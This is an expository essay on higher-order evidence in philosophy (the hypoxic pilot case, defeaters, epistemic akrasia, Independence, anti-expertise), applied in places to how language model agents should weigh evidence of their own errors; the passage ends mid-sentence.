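# Self-monitoring and higher-order evidence in AI reasoning agents

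## Evidence about the world and evidence about one's own reasoning

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has reasoned, rather than about the subject of their reasoning. A doctor who finds out that she has been awake for 36 hours learns nothing new about her patient, but the discovery seems to bear on her diagnosis. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, traces the topic to debates about disagreement between equally well-informed people, in which the philosopher Thomas Kelly introduced the term in 2005. The topic also applies to AI systems that reason in writing, make mistakes, and then receive information about those mistakes.

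### A pilot's calculation

The standard example, as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is about a pilot named Aisha who is flying a small, unpressurized airplane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She looks at the gauges, dials and maps. She knows that these readings support one of two answers, enough fuel or not enough, to a degree of 0.99, and she has to work out which. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the readings support. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to be at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get it right only half the time.

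The readings are Aisha's first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question she is trying to answer. The altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether her reasoning about that question was sound or reliable.

It seems she should now be less confident in her answer about the fuel, since it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific as if nothing had happened. But the oxygen in the cabin has nothing to do with the fuel in the tank, and the readings still support her answer. If she stays confident while accepting that her confidence is probably unfounded, she is in a state philosophers call epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while believing that one's evidence does not justify it.

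### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

Much of the literature treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates degrees of belief with its writer's own beliefs. He strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will stay alive until his next conference presentation, and is less confident that the presentation will go well.

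Odds are another way of writing the same thing. They compare the credence in a claim with the credence in its denial, so a credence of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the credence in a claim H after learning evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

With odds the rule becomes easier to use:

new odds = old odds × [P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)]

The ratio in the brackets measures how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

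Suppose Aisha's odds on having enough fuel are 9 to 1, and a fuel-leak warning light comes on. Say the light comes on in 2% of flights that have enough fuel (a false alarm, or a leak too small to matter) and in 60% of flights that do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.60, or 1/30. Multiplying her odds by this ratio gives 9/30, or 3 to 10, so her credence falls from 0.9 to 3/13, about 0.23.

Applying the same rule to the altitude gives a ratio of 1, because a risk of hypoxia is equally probable whether or not the flight has enough fuel. The odds stay at 9 to 1, so Bayes' rule, applied this simply, gives Aisha no reason to change her mind. But the rule takes her starting odds as given, and they came from the calculation that the altitude throws into doubt. If she ought to be less confident, the explanation has to involve how she got those odds.

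### Three kinds of defeat

A defeater is new information that takes away the justification for a belief. In *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, DiPaolo (2016) compares the hypoxia case with two more familiar kinds of defeater.

A rebutting defeater, such as the fuel-leak light, is evidence that the conclusion is false. DiPaolo's example is a man who has seen many white swans, concludes that all swans are white, and then learns of a black one.

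An undercutting defeater weakens the support that evidence gives a conclusion without being evidence against the conclusion. For example, Coco sees a wall that looks red and believes that it is red, but then learns that a red light is shining on it. The wall's appearance is now only weak evidence that it is red, but she has no new evidence that it is some other colour, since red walls also look red under red light.

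Higher-order defeat is the loss of justification for a conclusion because of evidence that the reasoning behind it was faulty. In DiPaolo's version of the pilot's case, a full tank lasts 20,000 miles and the tank is three-quarters full, so the plane can fly another 15,000 miles. The pilot has flown 5,000 of the 16,000 miles to Hawaii, so 11,000 remain. These figures entail that she has enough fuel to get there. Then air traffic control warns her that her oxygen has dropped and that any reasoning she has done in the last five minutes has probably gone wrong without her noticing.

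That warning does not weaken the support that the figures give the pilot's belief that she has enough fuel. DiPaolo credits the philosopher Joshua Schechter with a test that shows this. The probability that a red-looking wall is red goes down once we add that a red light is shining on it. The probability that the pilot has enough fuel, given the figures, is 1, and it remains 1 if we add that she has hypoxia. So if the warning defeats her belief, it must do so in some other way.

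### What is peculiar about evidence of one's own error

Higher-order evidence is peculiar in that it raises doubt about whether an earlier belief was reasonable when it was formed. When Coco learns about the red light, she can still say that her earlier belief was a sensible response to what she had seen. The pilot cannot be confident that hers was, because if she takes the warning seriously, she has to wonder whether the figures ever supported her conclusion.

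In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye imagines a detective who believes that Jack is the murderer because this best explains the fingerprints and the witnesses' testimony. The detective is then told that a drug has made his judgments in homicide cases no more reliable than coin flips. He should not infer that Jack's guilt is a poor explanation of the fingerprints. That inference would make sense if he had learned that somebody planted the prints. The news about the drug gives him a reason to distrust his assessment of how the evidence bears on the case, but not a reason to think that it bears on the case differently.

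Higher-order evidence also concerns a particular agent. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) describes a volunteer in a drug experiment who is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people almost always wrong about such puzzles, even though they feel normal. Christensen argues that the volunteer's confidence should drop, even if he is among the 20% who are immune. A friend who has solved the same puzzle and knows about the drug in his coffee has no reason to change her answer. Unlike most evidence, then, the news about the drug should affect two people differently even when they share all their information.

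The same relativity shows up within a single person over time. In Christensen's example, a scientist thinks on Sunday about an experimental result that she may get on Monday and that would strongly support her hypothesis. On Sunday she can reason that if the result comes in, the hypothesis is very probably true, even if someone drugs her Monday coffee and muddles her sense of what explains what. On Monday, having learned that the result came in and that someone drugged her coffee, she should not be confident in the hypothesis. By contrast, a power surge that throws off her instrument would spoil the result's value equally in her Sunday and Monday reasoning. Christensen does not go so far as to call the drug case a counterexample to Bayesian updating, because on Monday the scientist also learns that it is now Monday, and how to update on such facts is a hard problem in its own right.

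Finally, higher-order evidence usually calls a conclusion into question regardless of what the conclusion is. DiPaolo calls this feature object-independence. If the pilot had calculated that she did *not* have enough fuel, the warning from air traffic control would have given her just as much reason to reconsider. The red light, by contrast, gives no reason for doubt to someone who believes that the wall is not red. DiPaolo's claim is about *whether* a belief needs revising, and he leaves open what the revised belief should be.

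### Unsound or merely unreliable

Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for several things. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes evidence about whether a way of responding to evidence is reliable, meaning that it tends to lead to true beliefs, from evidence about whether it is rational. Someone who trusts a textbook that happens to be full of fabrications is rational but unreliable. Someone who believes every prediction of an apparent crackpot who can in fact see the future is reliable but irrational. Ye gives the example of a doctor affected by a drug that makes her miss crucial symptoms. Her reasoning from the symptoms she does notice may be faultless, but her diagnoses will still often be wrong.

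The distinction matters for AI because it is usually much easier to check whether an answer is correct than whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, points out that a conclusion can be true even though the reasoning was defective, or false even though the reasoning was sound, if the inputs were misleading. A record of right and wrong answers is direct evidence of reliability, but it is evidence of soundness only to the extent that reliability and soundness are correlated.

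### Language model agents

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. A language model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run some code, and the program executes the command and adds the output to the text. The model then continues from there.

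The model typically writes out intermediate steps, called its written reasoning, before it answers. These steps influence the answer because every later token depends on the text so far. But they are not a transcript of the network's internal computation, and a model can reach an answer in a way that its written reasoning leaves out.

Agolli gives a case similar in structure to Aisha's. A user asks an agent whether a software library contains a security vulnerability. The agent reads the source code, traces how one function handles input from untrusted users, and soundly infers that an attacker could use the function to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations with these features have usually turned out to be defective, but doesn't identify a particular mistake. The warning is wrong in this case, but the agent has no way of knowing that.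 The source code is first-order evidence and the warning is higher-order evidence.

A reviewer's warning that doesn't identify an error is close to pure higher-order evidence. Most of the evidence an agent receives is more mixed. Suppose it writes a function, claims that the function works, and sees it fail a test. The failure is first-order evidence against the claim. It also suggests that the agent's reasoning went wrong somewhere, unless the test itself is broken. Even after fixing the function, the agent therefore has some reason to recheck whatever else it wrote in the same session. Whiting notes that the same consideration can be both first-order and higher-order evidence, and failed tests seem to be an example.

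Disagreement between repeated attempts is another source of evidence about a model's own reasoning. A model can answer the same question many times, and the answers may differ because a program normally picks each token with some randomness. Christensen gives a human example in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in past disagreements each has been right equally often. The one who got $43 should end up about equally confident in the two figures. If six of an agent's ten attempts give one answer and four give another, and only one answer can be right, then at least four attempts went wrong. Agreement between attempts is less reassuring than agreement between friends, since all ten attempts come from one network and can share its faults.

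Another source of evidence is the agent's track record of graded answers. With enough of them, one can check the agent's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. The record can also provide evidence that a warning about a single answer cannot.

### One error and a tendency to err

An agent that learns one of its answers is wrong, or probably wrong, has reason to recheck that answer. Learning that it tends to make a certain kind of error bears on every answer of the relevant kind, including ones it has not given yet, but leaves open whether any particular answer is affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a witness who saw a murder at close range, confidently picks a man out of a line-up, and then reads that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially when under stress. She has learned something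 about eyewitnesses in general but found no specific fault in her own identification, and it isn't obvious how much this should lower her confidence, given that she saw the man's face.

A tendency to err can also have a direction. Aisha's hypoxia has none, since she learns that her calculation is as likely to be wrong as right, but not which way it would go wrong. Christensen's weather forecaster learns that he has been systematically too optimistic, so he should lower his credence in fair weather tomorrow. Other biases call for an upward adjustment. DiPaolo imagines two voters, a Republican and a Democrat, who each think their own party is likely, but not terribly likely, to win the next presidential election. Both suffer from "protective pessimism", a habit of putting less confidence in outcomes they want than their evidence supports. When they learn this, each should become *more* confident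 that their side will win.

A graded record may show specifically which way an agent tends to err. Suppose the record shows that the agent often declares libraries safe when they contain a flaw, but almost never reports a flaw that isn't there. The agent should then be less confident in its next verdict of "safe", but may not need to lower its confidence in a verdict of "vulnerable". This departs from object-independence, because whether the agent should revise now depends on what it concluded. DiPaolo allows that such cases could exist but suspects that they would be non-standard. They could be common among agents whose past answers people grade by the thousand.

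## Whether evidence of error should change the conclusion

Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, seems to have reason to doubt her answer about the fuel even though her readings still support it. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that defeat by evidence of faulty reasoning raises a puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order evidence turns Lasonen-Aarnio's starting point into an argument with five premises.

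### The argument

The argument uses a version of the story in which the readings entail that Aisha has enough fuel, so she must have enough if they are right.

1. Aisha's first-order evidence entails that she has enough fuel.
2. After she learns about the risk of hypoxia, her total evidence still entails this.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So after learning about the risk, Aisha must believe that she has enough fuel.
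5. But after learning about the risk, she must suspend judgment about whether she has enough fuel.

The conclusion is that rationality requires Aisha to violate one of its requirements. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject premise 1, 2, 3 or 5, since 4 follows from 2 and 3.

Premise 1 is stipulated in the example. The objection that evidence in real life seldom entails anything doesn't weaken the argument much, because the same argument can be made without entailment. Lasonen-Aarnio makes it about a perceptual belief, and Christensen makes it about inductive reasoning, where the evidence makes a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

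### Denying that the evidence settles the matter

Richard Feldman's (2005) view amounts to rejecting premise 2. He holds that the evidence of hypoxia defeats the evidence about the fuel, so Aisha's total evidence no longer supports her answer. If he is right, she follows her evidence and violates no requirement when she suspends judgment.

Smithies replies in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence* that the warning cannot undo an entailment, as Schechter's test also shows. His reply works even if the pilot is not certain of her readings. Suppose her evidence makes it 95% probable that the readings are all correct. They entail that she has enough fuel, so it is at least 95% probable that she does. Hypoxia here impairs her arithmetic but not her eyesight, so the warning does not change the probability that the readings are correct. Her evidence therefore still makes the conclusion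 at least 95% probable, whatever she now thinks of her ability to work it out.

Perhaps Aisha can still see the readings but no longer has them as evidence. Whiting discusses González de Prado's proposal that people possess a fact as evidence only if they are in a position to use it competently. For example, a detective might know that the chauffeur's fingerprints are on the gun but wrongly believe that somebody planted them. He can't competently treat the prints as a sign of guilt, so they don't count as evidence for him. Similarly, the warning might leave Aisha unable to use the readings competently, so she would have less evidence.

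Whiting doubts that a warning has this effect. Serena Williams could win a rally with an expertly played slice even as her coach, who is usually right, shouts for a lob. Similarly, Aisha did her calculation correctly, and it is hard to see how noticing her altitude could change that. Premise 2 seems fairly secure, at least when the evidence entails the conclusion.

Other defenders of defeat allow exceptions to premise 3. They hold that people should usually believe what their evidence entails, but not when they have good reason to think they misjudged it. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that if a warning can override the original rule, it should also be able to override the rule with the exception built in, which starts a regress. A more modest change would be to say that evidence permits belief but never requires it. This doesn't remove the conflict, because Aisha would then be permitted to believe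 something she must not believe.

### Keeping the belief

Two positions reject premise 5 and hold that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel, but they differ on what she should think of her own reasoning.

According to the steadfast view, she should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. Michael Titelbaum defends a similar position with the slogan "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". He starts from the claim that epistemic akrasia, which is holding a belief while also believing that it is irrational to hold it, is always irrational. Suppose a detective has clues that support the butler's innocence, but an assistant tells him that it is irrational to believe the butler is innocent. If the clues made it rational to believe in the butler's innocence, and the assistant's remark made it rational to consider that belief irrational, the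 detective could be rationally akratic. Titelbaum thinks this is impossible. Since the clues do support innocence, he concludes that the assistant's remark cannot make it rational for the detective to consider his belief irrational.

This protects the detective from akrasia, but Daniel Greco points out in *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia* (2014) that a ban on all akrasia also rules out justified false beliefs about what one ought to believe. People seem able to have justified false beliefs about any other subject, so this exception needs explaining. Some steadfast philosophers answer that everyone has access, just by thinking, to enough grounds for the truth about what rationality requires, and that these grounds outweigh any misleading testimony. Whiting questions whether fallible people always have such grounds, and whether the grounds would always be strong enough.

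Thomas Kelly tentatively defended a steadfast response to disagreement in 2005, but later moved to a more moderate view on which first-order and higher-order evidence both count. The obvious objection to the steadfast view is that it is dogmatic. It would be shockingly irresponsible for Aisha to set off for Hawaii with a plane full of passengers, even if her sums happened to be right. Smithies accepts the steadfast view, but only as a description of ideal rationality. He thinks a human pilot who reasoned this way would be irrational.

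The alternative view, level-splitting, is that each belief should fit the evidence that bears on it. Aisha's readings support the belief that she has enough fuel, and her altitude supports the belief that she probably reasoned badly, so she should hold both. Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson have defended this view, and Coates, in *Rational Epistemic Akrasia*, argues that there can be sufficient evidence both for a belief and for the judgment that it is irrational. Level-splitters don't have to explain away any of Aisha's evidence, but they have to accept that akrasia can be rational.

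Many philosophers find level-splitting implausible. If the detective combines his two beliefs, he gets "the butler is innocent, but it is irrational for me to believe that". A level-splitter can respond that it is sometimes rational to hold two beliefs but not to combine them, although this gives up a principle that is plausible in its own right. Whiting also asks how the detective would act. The detective might release the butler because he thinks him innocent, while advising his colleagues to stop the release because he thinks his own belief irrational.

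### Horowitz's bootstrapping argument

Sophie Horowitz's objection to level-splitting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that it would allow bootstrapping. Bootstrapping means building up a good track record for a method by checking its results only against those same results. With some made-up numbers, the argument goes like this:

1. Aisha makes ten flights at a dangerous altitude and calculates her fuel on each. Every time, she stays 99% confident in her answer, as level-splitting allows, while accepting that pilots at this altitude do no better than a coin toss.
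2. She remembers her answers. If she is 99% confident that she had enough fuel on Monday, and "enough" was her answer on Monday, she can be 99% confident that Monday's answer was right.
3. Treating the flights as independent, she can be about 90% confident that all ten answers were right (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times).
4. Someone who was guessing would get ten out of ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so her record looks like strong evidence that she wasn't impaired. Suppose she initially gave a 1% chance to being immune to hypoxia and always right. If she takes the perfect record as given, that rises to about 91%.
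5. She concludes that she was probably never impaired.

Nothing in this process tested Aisha's calculations. She didn't measure the fuel left after landing or ask anybody to check her sums. If she had got five of the answers wrong, she would have counted those as successes too. Yet each step looks reasonable if she may keep her full confidence on each flight, which suggests that the mistake was to allow her that confidence.

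A level-splitter could try to reject step 2. Beliefs about one's own reasoning are supposed to follow the higher-order evidence, so perhaps Aisha may use her answers to plan a route but not to grade her calculations. That would block the absurd conclusion, but she could then permissibly be almost certain that she had enough fuel, and certain that this was her answer, without being allowed to infer that her answer was right.

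### Cases in which akrasia seems reasonable

Another reply is that some akratic beliefs seem sensible, so akrasia itself is not what makes bootstrapping bad. The usual example is the philosopher Timothy Williamson's clock, which has no markings and only a minute hand that jumps from one minute to the next. Chloe can see that the hand points to roughly 20 minutes past, but her eyesight isn't good enough to tell the exact minute. She should be most confident in the hand's actual position and less confident in positions further away.

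Suppose the hand is at 20, and that Chloe should therefore have a credence of 0.4 in 20, 0.2 in each of 19 and 21, and 0.1 in each of 18 and 22. She knows that her credence in 20 should be only 0.2 if the hand is really at 19 or 21, and only 0.1 if it is at 18 or 22. When she averages over these possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, her estimate of the credence she should have in 20 is 0.26. Her actual credence is 0.4. So she can tell that her credence is not too low and may well be too high, even though 0.4 is exactly what her evidence supports.

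Horowitz accepts akrasia in cases like this one because she thinks it can be rational when one should expect the evidence to point away from the truth. Aisha has no reason to expect this of her fuel gauges. Horowitz's critics consider the exception too narrow. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (2021), conclude that the case for principles against akrasia is "surprisingly weak".

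Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, offers his own paper as an example of how ordinary such doubts are. He is confident in its thesis because he thinks he has good arguments for it. But he has felt the same way about earlier theses and later decided that he had been overconfident, so he can't rule out that he should be less confident now. In a small model of his situation, the credence he should have in the thesis is 0.7, but he should also leave a 25% chance that the right credence is 0.6. Dorst argues that if this kind of uncertainty is rational, akrasia can be rational as well. (That is also the thesis he is worried about.)

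Some philosophers still want a general prohibition on akrasia. *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions* criticises the usual objections for focusing on akrasia's strange consequences for action and assertion, and argues that akrasia is wrong on purely epistemic grounds. Christensen takes a middle position in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), arguing that some akratic beliefs are rational and that typical ones are irrational for reasons other than being akratic. His position seems to fit the examples best. Bootstrapping is a serious problem for someone who tells Aisha to remain 99% confident, but Chloe's beliefs about the clock don't obviously commit her to anything similar.

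### Accepting the conflict

Christensen himself accepts the conclusion of the five-premise argument. According to Smithies, Christensen's earlier view was that evidence like Aisha's makes it impossible to satisfy three ideals together: respecting the first-order evidence, respecting the higher-order evidence, and having beliefs about the world that fit with one's beliefs about one's own reasoning. More recently, Christensen has described the conflict as between a requirement to believe what one's evidence entails and a requirement to revise in light of higher-order evidence. He thinks lowering her confidence is still Aisha's best option, even though it violates a genuine requirement.

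Whiting raises two difficulties. If Aisha ought to believe that she has enough fuel and also ought not to believe it, it seems that she ought to do both, which nobody can do. Calling somebody irrational is also normally a criticism, but it's unclear how anyone could criticise Aisha for failing to meet standards that no one in her position could meet. Whiting does not consider either point decisive, since some philosophers reject the principles about "ought" behind these points. Christensen can also say that Aisha deserves criticism if she misses the best option available to her, but he then needs to explain what makes that option best, given that each option breaks some requirement.

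Alex Worsnip avoids a conflict within rationality by distinguishing two kinds of epistemic requirement. One concerns responding to evidence, and Aisha meets it by staying confident. The other concerns coherence, and she meets it by making her belief about the fuel fit her doubts about her reasoning. Whiting compares her situation to a choice between doing what is moral and doing what is prudent. But he wonders how different Worsnip's view is from Christensen's, since Aisha still falls short of some standard whatever she does.

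### Independence

If Aisha should lose confidence, something must prevent her from using her calculation to dismiss the warning. Christensen illustrates the problem with a logic puzzle in *Formulating Independence*. A source Alicia knows is reliable tells her that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or both Layla and Lola were. Alicia correctly works out that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was, and becomes 99% confident of this. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 30% of the time, even though they feel clear-headed. She has taken it before, with the same effect. Christensen assumes that she should now be about 70% confident.

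Under the principle of Independence, an agent judging her own reliability must not rely on the reasoning she is judging. So Alicia may not argue that, since what the source told her is true and entails the conclusion she reached, the drug must not have affected her. All of these claims are correct, but she would be relying on the reasoning that the drug calls into question, and she would be just as satisfied with a wrong answer.

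It is hard to say exactly what Alicia has to set aside. Suppose two friends disagree about how to split a restaurant bill, and the first knows that the second is bad at sums containing the digit 7. If the bill contains three 7s, this is relevant to who is more likely to be right. The first friend couldn't use this information if she had to ignore the figures on the bill. Christensen therefore proposes that agents set aside what their evidence directly implies about the question, but not facts about what kind of evidence it is or how they reasoned from it. So Alicia's confidence should reflect how probable her conclusion is given that someone in her condition reached it from that sort of evidence, without counting the fact that the evidence entails it.

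She may still keep some of what she learned from the evidence. In another of Christensen's cases, a doctor named Freny uses a blood test to rule out two diseases, the first by simple reasoning and the second by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only complicated statistical thinking. She should remain confident that her patient doesn't have the first disease, because reaching that conclusion with an unimpaired ability is good evidence that it is true. She has no comparable reason to trust her conclusion about the second.

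Kelly objects that Independence makes rationality too easy. Suppose Bea gets the same puzzle and the same drug as Alicia, but makes a mistake and becomes 99% confident of the wrong answer. She then lowers her confidence to 70% to account for the drug. If she no longer has to consider what the source's statements imply, she seems to have done everything right, despite her original mistake.

Christensen answers that Bea has responded well to part of her evidence, but that someone who got every step right is still more rational than she is. This seems correct but incomplete. Bea is still 70% confident in the wrong answer, while Alicia is 70% confident in the right one, so the adjustment hasn't erased the difference between them. It would in Aisha's case, where the warning reduces her reliability to that of a coin toss. A pilot who had botched the calculation would end up exactly as uncertain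 as Aisha, and we could tell which of them had reasoned better only by looking at how they got there.

Another worry is that Independence leads to scepticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two versions of the principle. The strict version requires people to revise a belief to the extent that they *lack* good independent reason to trust it, while the more lenient version requires revision to the extent that they *have* good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

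The difference matters when a challenge targets many beliefs at once. Suppose somebody asks whether any of a person's moral beliefs are reliable. To answer independently, she would have to set all of them aside. But as Adam Elga argues, she would then have almost nothing left to judge anyone's moral reliability by. Under the strict version, she would have to give up her moral beliefs because she cannot show that she is reliable, while under the lenient version she can keep them because she cannot show that she is unreliable either. The same applies when she argues with a conspiracy theorist who rejects most of what she believes.

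The lenient version requires an explanation of why people may trust themselves when they have no independent evidence either way. Christensen suggests that everyone has a default entitlement to trust their own thinking, which evidence can then weaken or strengthen. It is hard to see how anyone could rationally believe anything without this entitlement. He also notes that no sharp line separates Alicia's drug from everyday fallibility, since one can imagine drugs that cause errors 30% of the time, then 1%, then 0.01%, and eventually drinks, such as coffee, that make people more reliable. If so, higher-order evidence is relevant to most of what people believe, not only to a few strange cases.

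Oddly, the lenient version may require Aisha to revise very little when she doubts a whole way of thinking, even though a doubt about one calculation can require a large revision. She can use everything else she knows to assess the doubt about the calculation, but the broader doubt leaves her with less to assess it with. In the extreme case, a reason to doubt all of her reasoning would also be a reason to doubt her inference from it to scepticism.

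### Plans to follow and plans to make

Independence limits what Aisha may use, but it doesn't explain why someone who cares about the truth should want that limit. Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield point out that higher-order evidence tends to make ideally rational thinkers less accurate. They already believe what their first-order evidence supports, and first-order evidence is usually a good guide to the truth. A warning that they have made a mistake can only move them away from what that evidence supports.

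Schoenfield's solution is to distinguish the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Suppose someone needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late. The best plan for her to follow is "leave at 10:30", because if she followed it perfectly she would leave on time. But if she makes that plan, she will leave late, so the better plan for her to make is "leave at 10".

The same distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make applies to Aisha. One way to measure the inaccuracy of a credence is to square its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. In the original story, the readings support the right answer 99% of the time, so if Aisha perfectly followed the plan "be 99% confident in whatever the readings support", her average inaccuracy would be about 0.01. But at this altitude, someone who makes that plan ends up 99% confident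 in the truth half the time and 99% confident in a falsehood the other half, for an average inaccuracy of about 0.49. Someone who plans to have a credence of 0.5 after such a warning always has an inaccuracy of 0.25. Suspending judgment is therefore the better plan to make, even though following the readings would be the best plan if she could carry it out perfectly.

Explanations of this kind assume that the chance of a true belief doesn't cancel out the risk of a false one, and Smithies asks why. With the squared penalty, the two don't cancel out because a confident mistake raises the penalty more than a confident success lowers it. But if the penalty were the gap itself, both of Aisha's plans would average 0.5 and neither would be better. That measure rewards people for exaggerating, which is a good reason not to use it. Somebody who is 70% confident in a claim would expect a smaller penalty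 if she rounded her credence up to 1. So Schoenfield's argument depends on an assumption about how to measure accuracy, but the assumption seems defensible.

Horowitz makes two other objections to Schoenfield's view. One is that if what matters is the result of making a plan, "have a sandwich before reasoning" might be an excellent plan, since hungry people may reason badly, yet skipping a sandwich doesn't make anyone's beliefs irrational. Smithies tries to avoid this sort of problem by counting only a rule's direct effects on how well beliefs match the evidence. He borrows another of Horowitz's examples, in which a man is so afraid of spiders that he would reason better about everything else if he never believed one was nearby, but this doesn't make it rational for him to ignore a spider on the wall.

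The other objection is that the best plan may differ from person to person. A pilot who panics at every warning light might become more accurate by planning to ignore some of them. If so, Schoenfield's distinction explains why many people should plan to revise their beliefs after a warning, but not why everybody should. That may be acceptable for a theory about managing one's own limitations, but it would not show that rationality itself requires Aisha to change her mind.

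### Bad dispositions

On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, as Smithies describes it, a steadfast pilot who calculates correctly and then ignores a misleading warning still *knows* that there is enough fuel. But he is unreasonable, because his belief comes from a disposition to ignore warnings, which would also make him keep his belief when he really had made a mistake. We might similarly criticise a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossroads for having a bad habit, even though he caused no harm.

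This lets level-splitters explain why akrasia seems wrong, since akratic people typically show a tendency that would lead them to err on other occasions. Smithies objects that if the pilot knows he has enough fuel, it should be acceptable for him to act on this knowledge, but his family could justifiably be furious with him for doing so. Smithies also argues that knowledge requires good dispositions. Someone who believes Fermat's Last Theorem through wishful thinking doesn't know it, even though the theorem could not have been false, because wishful thinking would lead him to other false beliefs.

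Smithies therefore thinks that the pilot's evidence supports his belief but that the pilot does not hold it in the right way. To do so, he would have to respond to changes in what his evidence supports. If he would ignore a warning about hypoxia, he would also ignore a co-pilot who pointed out a routine slip on another day, and he would go on believing something false. Smithies concludes, surprisingly, that the stubborn pilot never knew he had enough fuel, so the warning does not destroy his knowledge. A pilot who would give up her belief if warned does know that she has enough fuel, until the warning arrives.

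Smithies allows that an ideally rational agent could keep her belief despite a misleading warning, because she would be sensitive enough to her evidence to remain confident only when her reasoning had been sound. He doesn't think any human can do this. Someone who stays confident when the warning is misleading will also have some tendency to stay confident when it is accurate.

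## How far confidence should move

If evidence of faulty reasoning should change an agent's confidence, the next question is by how much. In the cases so far, the warning included a number that determined how confident each agent should be, 0.5 for Aisha and about 0.7 for Alicia. A general rule behind these answers is hard to find, partly because it is hard even to describe an agent's doubts about its own credences without contradiction.

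### Doubting a credence while holding it

Suppose a doctor is over 99% sure that her patient has an embolism, but knows that she isn't perfect. She therefore gives more than a 5% chance to being badly wrong, which would mean being over 99% sure of the embolism when there isn't one, or under 1% sure of it when there is. This sounds like ordinary modesty. But an argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt implies that her credences break the laws of probability if she knows what they are:

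1. She knows that she is over 99% sure of the embolism, so she can be badly wrong only if there isn't one.
2. She gives more than 5% to being badly wrong, so she gives more than 5% to there being no embolism.
3. Her credence in the embolism is therefore below 95%, which contradicts the assumption that it is over 99%.

A little uncertainty about her own credences doesn't help. Suppose she gives a 2% chance to being under 1% sure of the embolism without realising it. She can then give at most a 3% chance to being badly wrong, which is this 2% plus the less than 1% she gives to there being no embolism.

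Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, prove limits on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are. They distinguish between learning that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it tracks the truth poorly, and learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to give wrong answers. A compass that points in random directions is unreliable, while one that always points south is anti-reliable.

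Egan and Elga argue that a person should never believe she is an anti-expert, someone whose beliefs on a subject are reliably false. If she knows that her first impressions are usually wrong, she can believe the opposite, just as a hiker who knows that her compass always points south can walk the other way. But if she learns that whatever she ends up believing about a question will be false, reversing her belief doesn't help, because the warning applies to the reversed belief as well. According to Egan and Elga, the only stable response is to suspend judgment, giving up the beliefs that would make her an anti-expert.

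For an unreliable faculty, they recommend weaker beliefs that give way more easily to other evidence. Their example is a teacher who learns that his memory is getting worse. He might lower his credence that a student's name is Sarah from 0.99 to 0.90. Suppose he then hears someone call her Kate, which he would be 20 times as likely to hear if her name were not Sarah. By Bayes' rule, a credence of 0.99 would fall to about 0.83, and a credence of 0.90 to about 0.31.

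Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that this calculation doesn't show why the news about the teacher's memory should lower his credence to 0.90, only what follows once it has. She thinks Egan and Elga face a trilemma. If the teacher calls his present self unreliable, he has a reason to revise his belief but becomes incoherent. If he refuses to call himself unreliable, he must either revise without a reason or keep his belief and ignore the evidence.

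Egan and Elga answer that he should believe he *has been* unreliable. Roush replies that a fault in his past self gives him no reason to change what he thinks now. This seems too quick, since his present belief may rest entirely on what his past self did. If he is sure of the name only because he remembered it yesterday, a reason to distrust that memory also gives him reason to be less sure today. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, rejects Egan and Elga's conclusion more directly, by describing cases in which real people become more rational by believing that they are anti-experts.

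An agent learns nothing by comparing a credence with itself. If the doctor is certain that her credence in an embolism is 0.99, then supposing that it is 0.99 adds nothing to what she already believes, so her credence stays at 0.99. To find an error in it, she has to compare it with something else. Some philosophers compare it with the credence that would be rational, and others with how often she is right.

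### Matching credence to what would be rational

*Rational Reflection* (Christensen 2010) starts with two people who are each 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat. Ava doubts that 70% is exactly what her evidence supports, since the evidence is messy and she could have misjudged it in either direction. This doubt doesn't seem to be a reason to change her credence. Brayden, a staunch Republican, learns that he almost always overestimates the chance of outcomes he dislikes and never underestimates it, so he should become less confident.

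The principle of Rational Reflection explains the difference:

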